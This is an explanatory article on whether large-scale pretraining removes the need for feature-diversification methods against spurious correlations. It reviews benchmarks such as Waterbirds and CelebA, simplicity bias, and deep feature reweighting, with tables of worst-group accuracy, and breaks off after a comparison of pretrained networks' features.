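# Does large-scale pretraining remove the need for feature diversification?

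## What problem does feature diversification address?

Feature diversification is a family of training methods for neural networks. A network that learns to classify from examples often relies on one property of the input that predicts the label well and neglects other predictive properties. This is a problem because the property it relies on may predict the label only in the training data. A diversification method trains the network, or a set of networks, to use the neglected properties as well. But most people now start from a network that has already been trained on a very large general collection of images or text, a stage called pretraining. Such a network may already have learned the neglected properties before it is trained on the new task, in which case diversification may add little.

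The usual example of the failure is a dataset of bird pictures, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either open water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In the training images about 95% of each kind of bird sits on its matching background. That gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, 4,795 images in all. (Anyone who looks these numbers up should know that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list the sizes and the groups in different orders, so that the 56 seem to be landbirds on water. They are waterbirds on land.)

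A classifier that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%) and the other 240 wrong. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each (*Mind the GAP*, 2024), so the same classifier gets exactly 50% of the images right. But Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their share of the training data when they compute average accuracy, and by that measure it still scores 95%.

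In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, the property of the input that defines the label. The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. A group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. The minority groups are the two in which the background predicts the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 0% for a model that classifies by background alone.

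Real networks do better than that, though not by as much as their average accuracy suggests. The usual way to train one is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$. The 240 exceptions in Waterbirds supply only 5% of the terms in that sum. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM. After one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, nearly the same as the background reader. After 300 passes, it scored 97.3% and 60.0%. By then it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the remaining errors are failures to generalize from the exceptions it had fitted to new ones.

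If the group of every training image is known, Group DRO can address the problem directly. Sagawa and colleagues proposed this method, which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, $\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)$. With one pass through the data, it raised WGA from 6.7% to 86.0%. But it requires group labels, so someone must already have noticed the shortcut.

That ResNet-50 was already pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so pretraining on that scale does not remove the problem by itself. To see where pretraining might help, we can divide a classifier into two parts. The first part, which is most of the network, turns an image into a list of numbers, its internal features. The second is a final linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of those features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Someone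 adapting a pretrained network to a new task can freeze the first part and train only a new final layer (linear probing), or continue training all the weights (full fine-tuning). Sagawa and colleagues used full fine-tuning. A property such as the kind of bird is decodable if a linear classifier can recover it from the internal features, whether or not the network's own final layer uses it.

There are two reasons for caution about Waterbirds numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues rebuilt the dataset at several strengths of correlation, and the WGA of ERM fell from 91.9% with no correlation to 73.8% at the usual 95% and 38.4% when the training set had no exceptions. Their 73.8% and the 60.0% above are nominally the same measurement, so a difference of a few points between two papers means little. Some of the labels are also wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning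 with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes a known error in which three landbird species are labeled as waterbirds.

### The other benchmarks

CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the shortcut is gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, which is common in contradictions because of how crowdworkers wrote the data. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, in which the task is to classify a car as urban (such as a sedan) or country (such as a truck). Each image has two shortcuts, the background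 and an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow.

The table gives each dataset's group structure and how ordinary training does on it. The first three rows come from Sagawa and colleagues. The CivilComments row comes from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), which balanced the two classes during training and reported results only for the worst group. The UrbanCars accuracies come from *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026).

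| Benchmark | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM average | ERM worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 4 | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity term | – | 61.4% |
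| UrbanCars | 8 | 8,000 | about 10 cars of each type with both shortcuts broken | 98.5% | 20.0% |

The datasets share a format but differ in how the spurious feature correlates with the label. In CelebA, 98% of the men are not blond, but neither are 76% of the women, so a classifier given only gender would do best to answer "not blond" for everybody. Gender can therefore only shift a prediction that the network bases on other evidence. In CivilComments the correlation is weak, with 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity being toxic against 7.9% of the rest. CivilComments also has two versions. LaBonte and colleagues merge all the identities into one spurious feature and get four groups, while the original benchmark, *WILDS* (2020), crosses eight identities with the toxicity label and gets 16 overlapping groups. WGAs from the two versions are not comparable.

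UrbanCars is the harshest of the five. Each shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the other, so both disagree with it in only 0.25% of the images. In the published version, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), an ERM network scored 97.6% on data like the training set. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower where only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower where only the object was, and 69.2 points lower where both were. Either cue could partly compensate for the other, so tests that make only one cue misleading at a time can easily underestimate how much a network relies on shortcuts.

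### Simplicity bias

It is odd that a network should prefer the background, since the bird defines the label and the background only matches it most of the time. The leading explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest predictive feature and neglect harder ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that this bias can be extreme.

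Their best-known test uses composite images, with a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 below. One class always pairs a 0 with an automobile, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to predict the label, but the digit is much easier to learn. To find out which half a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one half among the test images so that it no longer predicted the label. They then measured AUC, which scores how well the outputs separate the classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC fell to about 0.5 when they shuffled the digits, but stayed at 1.00 when they shuffled the photographs, and the network's raw outputs hardly changed. This held for all four architectures they tried. The networks were capable of learning the photographs, since one that could use only the photographs reached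 95.4%.

They found the same with synthetic data, where they measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. One coordinate needed only one piece. On each of the others, the two classes lay in seven alternating bands, which takes six pieces. They then added noise to the simple coordinate so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and left the banded ones perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple coordinate alone and reached only about 95% accuracy on the test set, although networks of the same size reached about 100% when given only the banded coordinates. This is their most troubling result, because it means that networks can rely on a simpler feature even when a more complex one would give them higher accuracy, which training is supposed to optimize.

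How completely networks neglect the harder feature depends on the data. In the composite images, the digit always matched the label, so training never penalized a network for using it. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a digit above a car or a truck and varied the correlation between digit and label. With a perfect correlation, worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 0%, as Shah and colleagues would predict. When the digit was misleading in just 1% or 5% of the training images, the networks learned the photographs well. This is somewhat at odds with the noisy-coordinate result, perhaps because seven alternating bands are unusually hard to learn. Natural data are probably closer to the case of imperfect correlation, but these experiments don't support a much more precise claim.

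An ordinary ensemble, which pools the votes of several networks trained from different random starts, does not get around the bias if the bias leads every network to the same features. Shah and colleagues tested this on two synthetic datasets, choosing the amount of data so that a single network scored about 75% on either. In one, all the features were equally simple. Different networks learned different features by chance, and ensembles of five and ten gained roughly 15 and 20 points. In the other, one noisy feature was simpler than the rest. Every network learned that feature and misclassified the same examples, and ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. In cases like the second, the networks have to be deliberately made to learn different features.

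Some theory now supports this. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, proved that in a two-layer network, a shortcut's early contribution to the output grows in proportion to its correlation with the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a setting where the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs and a third input usually agrees with the label. They showed that gradient descent learns the third input first, exponentially fast, and that this shortcut then suppresses the true signal. The full proof requires a near-perfect correlation between the third input and the label. In their simulations with weaker correlations, the network eventually learned the true signal but also kept the shortcut.

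### What diversification is for

Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the background doesn't match the type of bird. Without them, "classify the bird" and "classify the background" would fit the training data equally well, and a lower training loss would not be evidence for either. Feature diversification addresses this problem. It tries to make sure that at least one network learns to recognise the bird, and leaves the choice between features to a later step with a little more information, such as a handful of labelled exceptions. If ordinary training has learned only the background, that later step cannot choose the bird. LaBonte and colleagues observe that methods which train several predictors to disagree suit data with a complete correlation, but underperform on less extreme benchmarks, where the minority groups do have members.

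The reasoning so far concerns features that a network learns, or fails to learn, from the task's own training data, but pretraining supplies features from other data. The review *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) still described it as unclear how to mitigate shortcuts when pretraining on general data and then fine-tuning on a small dataset. This is difficult partly because a pretrained network can misclassify a gull in a forest for quite different reasons, which require different fixes. The question of whether pretraining removes the need for diversification therefore has three parts.

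- **Does the pretrained network represent the core feature?** If no linear classifier can recover the kind of bird from the internal features, a new final layer cannot help. Something has to put the feature there, whether that is better pretraining, further training or diversification.
- **Does the final classifier give it weight?** A network may represent the bird perfectly well and still answer by the background, because somebody fitted its final layer on data where the background is right 95% of the time. The fault then lies in one layer, and diversification would supply a feature that the network already has.
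- **Does training on the new task preserve it?** Full fine-tuning changes the internal features along with the final layer, and it is gradient descent like any other, with the same bias.

Shah and colleagues tested a small version of that last case. They took a network that already classified perfectly using the banded coordinates and trained it further on data that also contained the simple coordinate. The network began to rely on the simple coordinate too, and still relied on the bands, but much less than before. When they blended the trained weights with at least an equal share of random ones before the further training, the network ended up relying on the simple coordinate alone.

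## Do trained networks contain core features that they fail to use?

Trained networks often contain core features that they fail to use. Kirichenko and colleagues took Waterbirds classifiers with poor worst-group accuracy (WGA) and retested them on the same birds against a plain grey background. WGA rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for the network trained with the usual correlation between bird type and background, and from 38.4% to 94.0% for the one trained on data where the two always matched. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so training with the background shortcut had barely reduced the networks' ability to recognise birds.

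They also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird became the shortcut. After training without exceptions, WGA was 36.1% on ordinary test images and 92.7% on pictures of the background alone. The network relied on the bird in this case, although researchers often describe networks as biased towards backgrounds.

In these networks, the bird and the background contributed almost separately to the score for each class. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A network that misclassified a waterbird in a forest may therefore have recognised the bird but been influenced more by the forest.

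### Decodable features and used features

A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose the final layer, or head, receives just two features, a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$. Each is $+1$ or $-1$, and so is the label $y$. The core feature always equals the label. The spurious feature equals the label in 95% of the training examples and has the opposite sign in the other 5%. Now take a head that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 2, and predicts the sign of

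$$c + 2s.$$

The score is $y + 2y = 3y$ on a majority example, which has the right sign, and $y - 2y = -y$ on a minority example, which has the wrong sign. This head therefore gets every minority example wrong, even though one of its two inputs equals the label. A new head with weights 1 and 0 gets every example right with the same features.

Ordinary training can easily produce the bad head. Logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear classifier, minimizes the average of $\ell(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the label times the score. With weights $a$ on the core feature and $b$ on the spurious one, $m$ is $a+b$ on majority examples and $a-b$ on minority examples. If $a$ is fixed at 1, raising $b$ from 0 to 2 cuts the average training loss from 0.31 to 0.11, because 95% of the examples get a more confident correct answer. (A large enough $a$ with $b=0$ would lower the loss further,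 but real core features are noisier than this one.) If the two kinds of example are equally common, the average loss is $\frac{1}{2}[\ell(a+b) + \ell(a-b)]$. Since $\ell$ is convex, this loss is smallest at $b=0$ for any $a$, so logistic regression on the same features gives the spurious one no weight.

A feature can therefore be decodable without having much influence on the answer. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test measured influence and showed that their networks ignored the photographs. It did not measure whether the photographs were decodable, which would require fitting a new linear classifier on the internal features.

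### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the decoding test into a repair, which they called deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full training set. This needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze everything else.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels. Keep all of its smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
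4. Run these examples through the frozen network and rescale each internal feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
5. Fit a new head by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\sum_j |w_j|$ to the loss and so pushes many of the weights $w_j$ to exactly zero.
6. Repeat the fit ten times with different random samples and average the ten sets of weights.

The penalty is there because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 images, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 internal features, so an unpenalized head can easily fit chance patterns. Removing the penalty lowered WGA on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 87.7%. The averaging matters more on CelebA, where a single fit got about 85% and an average of three got 88.6%. Only the penalty's strength needs tuning, and they tuned it on half of the held-out data before refitting on all of it.

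The table gives WGA on the four benchmarks. The last two columns come from a harsher version, in which the minority groups were absent from the network's original training data and appeared only in the data used to train the new head.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO | ERM without minority groups | DFR on those features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
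| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO, although it needs group labels only for the held-out set. The gain is smallest on MultiNLI, where Group DRO is still three points ahead. Average accuracy, weighted as in Sagawa et al., fell by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, by five on CivilComments and by less than one on MultiNLI. Some loss is expected because the shortcut helps on data like the training set.

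The most striking of these results is on CivilComments without minority groups, where the network was trained only on toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless comments that don't. It scored 8.4% on its worst group, far worse than guessing, but another head trained on its internal features scored 66.5%.

The new head almost certainly could not have learned to recognise birds from the 500 balanced images alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues used the same images to retrain every layer of the network from random weights, WGA was 35.6%. The information about birds had to come from earlier training, either ERM on Waterbirds or the pretraining before it. All the networks in the table started from pretrained weights, and on Waterbirds DFR depends heavily on them.

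A follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), used DFR to measure the quality of features from different training methods. Kirichenko and colleagues summarize it as finding that features from ERM were highly competitive with those from specialized methods such as Group DRO. If that is right, much of the benefit of those methods came from the head rather than from better features.

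WGA depends heavily on which data the new head learns from and how they are balanced. If the head learns from balanced samples of the original training set instead of held-out data, WGA drops to 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments. This seems to be because the network has already fitted the exceptions in its training set, so their internal features differ from those of new exceptions. On CelebA, discarding the surplus from the large groups gave 88.3%, but keeping all the data and drawing from the small groups more often gave only 67.7%.

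*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) presents evidence that retraining the head produces these gains mainly because the held-out set has better group balance than the training set. It considers and rejects an explanation based on the geometry of features late in training and the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find. The paper also notes that the assumption behind the whole approach, that ERM learns core and spurious features together, still lacks substantial theoretical justification.

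### Networks without pretraining

Pretraining could have supplied the bird features, so training a network from random weights is a cleaner test of what ERM itself learns. Kirichenko and colleagues ran this test on Dominoes, their versions of Shah and colleagues' composite images. The 0 or 1 in the top half is again the shortcut. The bottom half defines the label and now comes in three levels of difficulty: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, and a car or a truck.

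The reason for decoding the features here, instead of just blanking out the digit, is that the network can still respond to a blank. A handwritten 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that looks only at the top half of the image may treat an empty top half as a 1. Fitting a new head on group-balanced data avoids this problem.

When the digit was misleading in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new head recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained only on the bottom halves. This was true for all three datasets, including cars and trucks. So ERM from random weights learns the harder feature if the training set contains some images with a misleading digit.

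When the correlation had no exceptions, all three networks scored 0% on their worst group. A new head still distinguished 7s from 9s with about 99% accuracy and did well on coats and dresses, but it did poorly on cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the core feature can be decoded if the correlation is below 100% or if the core and spurious features differ less in complexity than a digit and a photograph do.

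Even that may be a slight overstatement, given a control experiment in their appendix. They trained a network on the top halves alone, so it never saw a coat or a car, then fitted a new head on the full images. The new head scored 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks, where chance is 50%. A network trained only to tell 0 from 1 evidently also learns strokes and edges that happen to separate coats from dresses. Decoding from the network trained with a perfect shortcut was clearly better than this control for the 7s and 9s, at 99% against 92.5%, but no better for coats and dresses or for cars and trucks.

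So high decoding accuracy does not by itself show that a network learned the core feature from its task, because some of the accuracy may come from generic features that any trained network would have. Where a feature came from does not matter to someone who only wants a working classifier, but it does matter for whether diversification is needed. When the shortcut was perfect and the core feature was hard, ERM from random weights added nothing that a new head could use, and diversification methods were designed for that situation.

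Results on a coloured-digit dataset change more gradually. The task has five classes, each a pair of digits, and each class has its own colour in training. The network is small and starts from random weights. With no correlation between colour and class, ERM reached 94.5% accuracy on the worst group. The table shows the results as the correlation grew.

| Share of training digits in their class's colour | ERM | DFR |
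|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The head causes most of the damage at every level. But by the last row of the table, even the best available head falls 17 points short of what the network could have learned without the shortcut, and that gap comes from the features.

### Why the head prefers the shortcut

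Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, propose that the head can favour the wrong feature even when both are present because networks learn the simple feature many times over. They trained a small network to tell a handwritten 1 from a 5, with most of the 1s in shades of red and most of the 5s in shades of green, and set up the data so that shape predicted the label better than colour did. Of the network's 32 internal features, 26 were almost copies of the colour (a correlation above 90%) and 4 were almost copies of the shape. The network classified 99.9% of images correctly when the colours followed the training pattern and 59.1% when they were random.

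Duplication matters because, among heads that all fit the data, gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin head, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Suppose two features are equally informative, and this head gives each a weight of 1. If the first feature instead appears $d$ times, spreading its weight over the copies reduces the sum of squares, so the new maximum-margin head gives every input a weight of $\frac{2}{d+1}$. The copies together get $\frac{2d}{d+1}$, $d$ times the weight of the other feature. With five copies, the totals are 1.67 and 0.33, even though the two features predict the label equally well.

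Addepalli and colleagues added a penalty that makes the head keep enough information in its output to reconstruct all the internal features. Retraining only the head with this penalty, on the original biased data, raised accuracy on randomly coloured digits from 59.1% to 64.9%. This supports their diagnosis, but the gain is small and most of the problem remained.

*Freeze then Train* (2022) partly explains why ERM learns the core feature at all when the shortcut does so well. Using both features lowers the loss further than using either alone, but only if the core feature is reliable enough. When the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, the paper proves that the error after retraining the head can be $\eta_{core}^2/\eta_{spu}^2$ times the best achievable error, where $\eta_{core}$ and $\eta_{spu}$ measure how noisily each feature tracks the label. If the core feature has three times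 as much noise, that is a factor of nine. In this case ERM has not learned the core feature well enough, and no choice of head will fix it. Medical diagnosis might well be an example, since a disease can be hard to see while a marker on the image is obvious.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues also applied DFR to networks trained on ImageNet, where the shortcuts occur naturally. To test reliance on backgrounds, they used nine broad classes and fitted the new head on images in which each object had a random background. On test images of this kind, a head fitted on ordinary images predicted the background's class instead of the object's 14.8% of the time. The new head did so 11.2% of the time, so about three quarters of these errors remained.

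The texture experiment is more informative because it includes a network trained from scratch. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. When the two conflict, as in a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, an ordinary ResNet-50 goes with the shape 21.4% of the time. In Stylized ImageNet, each ImageNet picture is repainted in the style of a painting, which makes texture useless for classification. Fitting a new head to the ordinary network on this dataset raised the share of shape decisions to 34.0%. Training the whole network on it from scratch gave 81.4%.

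Retraining the head therefore closed about a fifth of the gap. The two methods came closer on a mixture of ordinary and stylized images, where the new head reached 30.6% and training from scratch only 34.7%. But the 81.4% shows that the architecture can rely on shape, and that a new head can't come close to this using features learned from ordinary ImageNet. Those features contain some shape information, but a model that classifies mostly by shape would need to learn different ones.

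### Where retraining the head falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on the task of telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. In the training set, 46% of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images so that validation and testing would include this missing group.

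| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Worst-group accuracy, as usually defined, rose from 64.4% under ERM to 77.7% after DFR. The paper reports a larger improvement, from 64.4% to 85.8%, because it tracks only the group that was worst under ERM, and a different group is worst after DFR. The improvement came with many more false alarms on benign lesions.

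I would be careful about attributing this result to shortcuts, because the patch seems to have done little harm. ERM was as accurate on malignant lesions with a patch as without one. A simpler explanation for its low accuracy on both is that only 12% of the training images are malignant, so the head learned to predict that class less often. A head fitted on equal numbers of each class would predict it more often, which is what the table shows.

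Le and colleagues also examined the network's internal features. DFR set 96% of the head's weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. It dropped some features that responded mainly to the patch and kept some that responded only to the lesion. But it also kept features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. In some images, maps of the regions that drove the prediction still highlighted the patch. This suggests that the repaired classifier still relies on the patch to some extent, although the evidence is a handful of example images. Le and colleagues warn that such maps may be inaccurate and that results from one dataset may not generalize.

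Mixed features can still be useful. If one internal feature carries $c+s$ and another carries $s$, a head can subtract the second from the first and get $c$ exactly. But mixing does rule out the easy repair of finding the bad features and deleting them. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried this repair on Waterbirds with frozen pretrained networks. They scored each internal feature by how much it depended on bird pixels compared with background pixels, and kept only those that depended most on the bird.

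With a ResNet-50, an ordinary head on all the features had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%, and keeping only the 100 best features raised it to 67.7%. The paper then uses group labels to train a linear transformation that splits the features into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. A head on the main directions of variation in the bird part reached 81.7%, close to the 82.9% from a head fitted on data with balanced backgrounds, which the paper treats as an upper bound. So the features contained the bird information and a linear map could separate it, but only with full knowledge of the shortcut. With DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, deleting features didn't help, probably because no single feature was mostly about the bird or mostly about the background.

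DFR's worst result is on a language task. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a system that automatically finds shortcuts in text. A language model generates small programs that detect surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word", and the system keeps the patterns that predict a label in the data. It then edits each pattern out of real examples to check whether the classifier depends on it. The patterns that pass serve as group labels for DFR. The paper tests this on MultiNLI with two pretrained networks, BERT and its more heavily pretrained successor RoBERTa. With BERT, fitting a new head lowered WGA from 62.1% under ERM to 37.9%. With RoBERTa, WGA barely changed (71.3% before, 70.9% after).

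This procedure shares little with the original one beyond the frozen network, so its result does not necessarily contradict the original finding that DFR raised WGA on MultiNLI by almost nine points, even though both used BERT.

| | Original DFR | Head-only DFR in *UNMASK* |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new head | Held-out set | Training set |
| Groups | Label and presence of a negation word | Label and presence of each discovered pattern (nine for BERT), pooled |
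| Penalty on weights | L1 | L2, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero |
| BERT, ERM to DFR | 65.9% to 74.7% | 62.1% to 37.9% |

The worst group in the *UNMASK* test has only 87 examples, so BERT's drop amounts to about 21 more errors per run, which is still too many to attribute to chance. Reusing the training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues also reused it in one variant and still improved on ERM. The role of the penalty is less clear. Ravuru and Srivastava switched to L2 because the L1 version was unstable on BERT, with overall accuracy of 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in three runs, while RoBERTa stayed above 87% in every run. The original BERT results varied by less than a point between runs. My best guess is that the pooled groups caused the drop, since balancing nine overlapping patterns at once produces a very different dataset from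 balancing negation alone, but nobody has tested the differences one at a time.

Their explanation is that the shortcuts in MultiNLI are spread over all three classes, so a new head on frozen features is too weak to undo them. The original result with the same network is evidence against a strong version of this explanation. A head that works proves that the core feature is decodable, but a head may fail only because it was trained on the wrong data. Consistent with this, they found that head-only DFR reduced BERT's dependence on the discovered patterns by about 62% while worst-group accuracy collapsed, so the new head apparently discarded useful information along with the shortcuts.

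*UNMASK* also includes a variant called DFR-FT, which did better than the head-only version on MultiNLI, with a WGA of 68.6% on BERT and 74.0% on RoBERTa. Despite the name, DFR-FT continues training all the network's weights on the balanced groups. It can therefore change the features, so its success doesn't show whether they were adequate before. On CivilComments, the head-only version did better for BERT, raising WGA from 59.0% to 71.8%, while DFR-FT reached 67.0%.

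## What does pretraining add to the features?

The bird features that Kirichenko and colleagues recovered with a new head could have come from ImageNet pretraining, from the Waterbirds training, or from both. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, by Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, separates the effects of the two. It is the main controlled study, but it is from October 2022, and its networks are small compared with the largest image models now in use.

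Izmailov and colleagues use the WGA of the new head fitted by DFR, called "DFR accuracy" below, to measure how decodable the core feature is. On a given dataset, they fit the same kind of head on the same held-out examples for every network, so a difference in DFR accuracy reflects the networks' features rather than the biased heads they learned in training. DFR accuracy is a lower bound on decodability, since DFR may miss the best possible linear head. They also fit heads that predict the background or the gender instead of the label, to measure how decodable the shortcut is.

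The experiments use the four familiar benchmarks and two others whose images look little like ImageNet photographs. In FMOW, the task is to classify the building or land use in a satellite image as one of 62 types, and the groups are regions of the world. In CXR-14, the task is to detect a collapsed lung in a chest X-ray. The shortcut is a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, so a network that relies on the tube will tend to miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

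### Group DRO mostly improves the head

If Group DRO works by learning better features, it should keep its lead over ERM after both get new heads. The table gives WGA before and after DFR, with Group DRO stopped at its best point on validation data.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM + DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO + DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
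| FMOW | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

With their original heads, the two methods are 22 points apart on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA, but with new heads they are within two points of each other on every dataset. Group DRO's advantage therefore came almost entirely from how its head weighted the features. A new head improved the best Group DRO runs only on FMOW. The held-out and test images there are several years newer than the training images, so the new head adapts to newer images as well as to the groups.

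Long training had a similar effect. Without early stopping, Group DRO's WGA on Waterbirds fell to 68.5%, no better than ERM, but a new head brought it back to 88.2%. The network had evidently come to rely more on the background late in training without losing much information about the bird. On CelebA, training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights throughout the network, produced the lowest WGA of all the settings tested but also the highest DFR accuracy.

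Some training choices did damage the features. Erasing random rectangles from the training images lowered DFR accuracy on Waterbirds, perhaps because a rectangle can easily cover a whole bird but not a whole background. On FMOW, blending pairs of training images lowered DFR accuracy from 42% to 30%.

This comparison included no diversification methods. Izmailov and colleagues name several they would like to see tested in the same way, and they leave open whether any training method can improve much on ERM's features once the pretrained network is fixed.

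### The choice of pretrained network matters more

They then kept ERM as the training method and varied the network, using 78 models each on Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 each on FMOW and CXR-14. On every dataset except CXR-14, DFR accuracy rose roughly linearly with ordinary average accuracy. WGA with the original head was much less predictable. Many Waterbirds models had a WGA near 20% regardless of their average accuracy, and the best WGA on CelebA, 51%, came from a model with lower average accuracy than the largest models.

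The best results came from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. The Large version, pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then fine-tuned on the standard, much smaller ImageNet-1k, reached a DFR accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. By comparison, switching between ERM and Group DRO had changed DFR accuracy by less than two points.

These models differ in architecture, size and pretraining all at once, so the straight line doesn't show which of the three matters. A cleaner test used a single architecture, ResNet-50, and changed only its starting weights. Random starting weights gave clearly worse features than pretrained ones on Waterbirds and FMOW. The gap was much smaller on CelebA, possibly because it has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds. Three kinds of ImageNet pretraining that use no labels did nearly as well as pretraining with labels, so the benefit doesn't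 depend on learning ImageNet's class names.

### Features from networks that never trained on the task

Skipping task training is the most direct test of whether pretraining already supplies the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues froze the internal weights of pretrained networks and fitted only the group-balanced head. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the DFR accuracy of the same networks after ordinary ERM training on the task.

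| Dataset | Pretrained network | No task training | After task training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 (ImageNet-1k) | 88.2% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds | ConvNeXt Large (ImageNet-22k) | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% |
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% |

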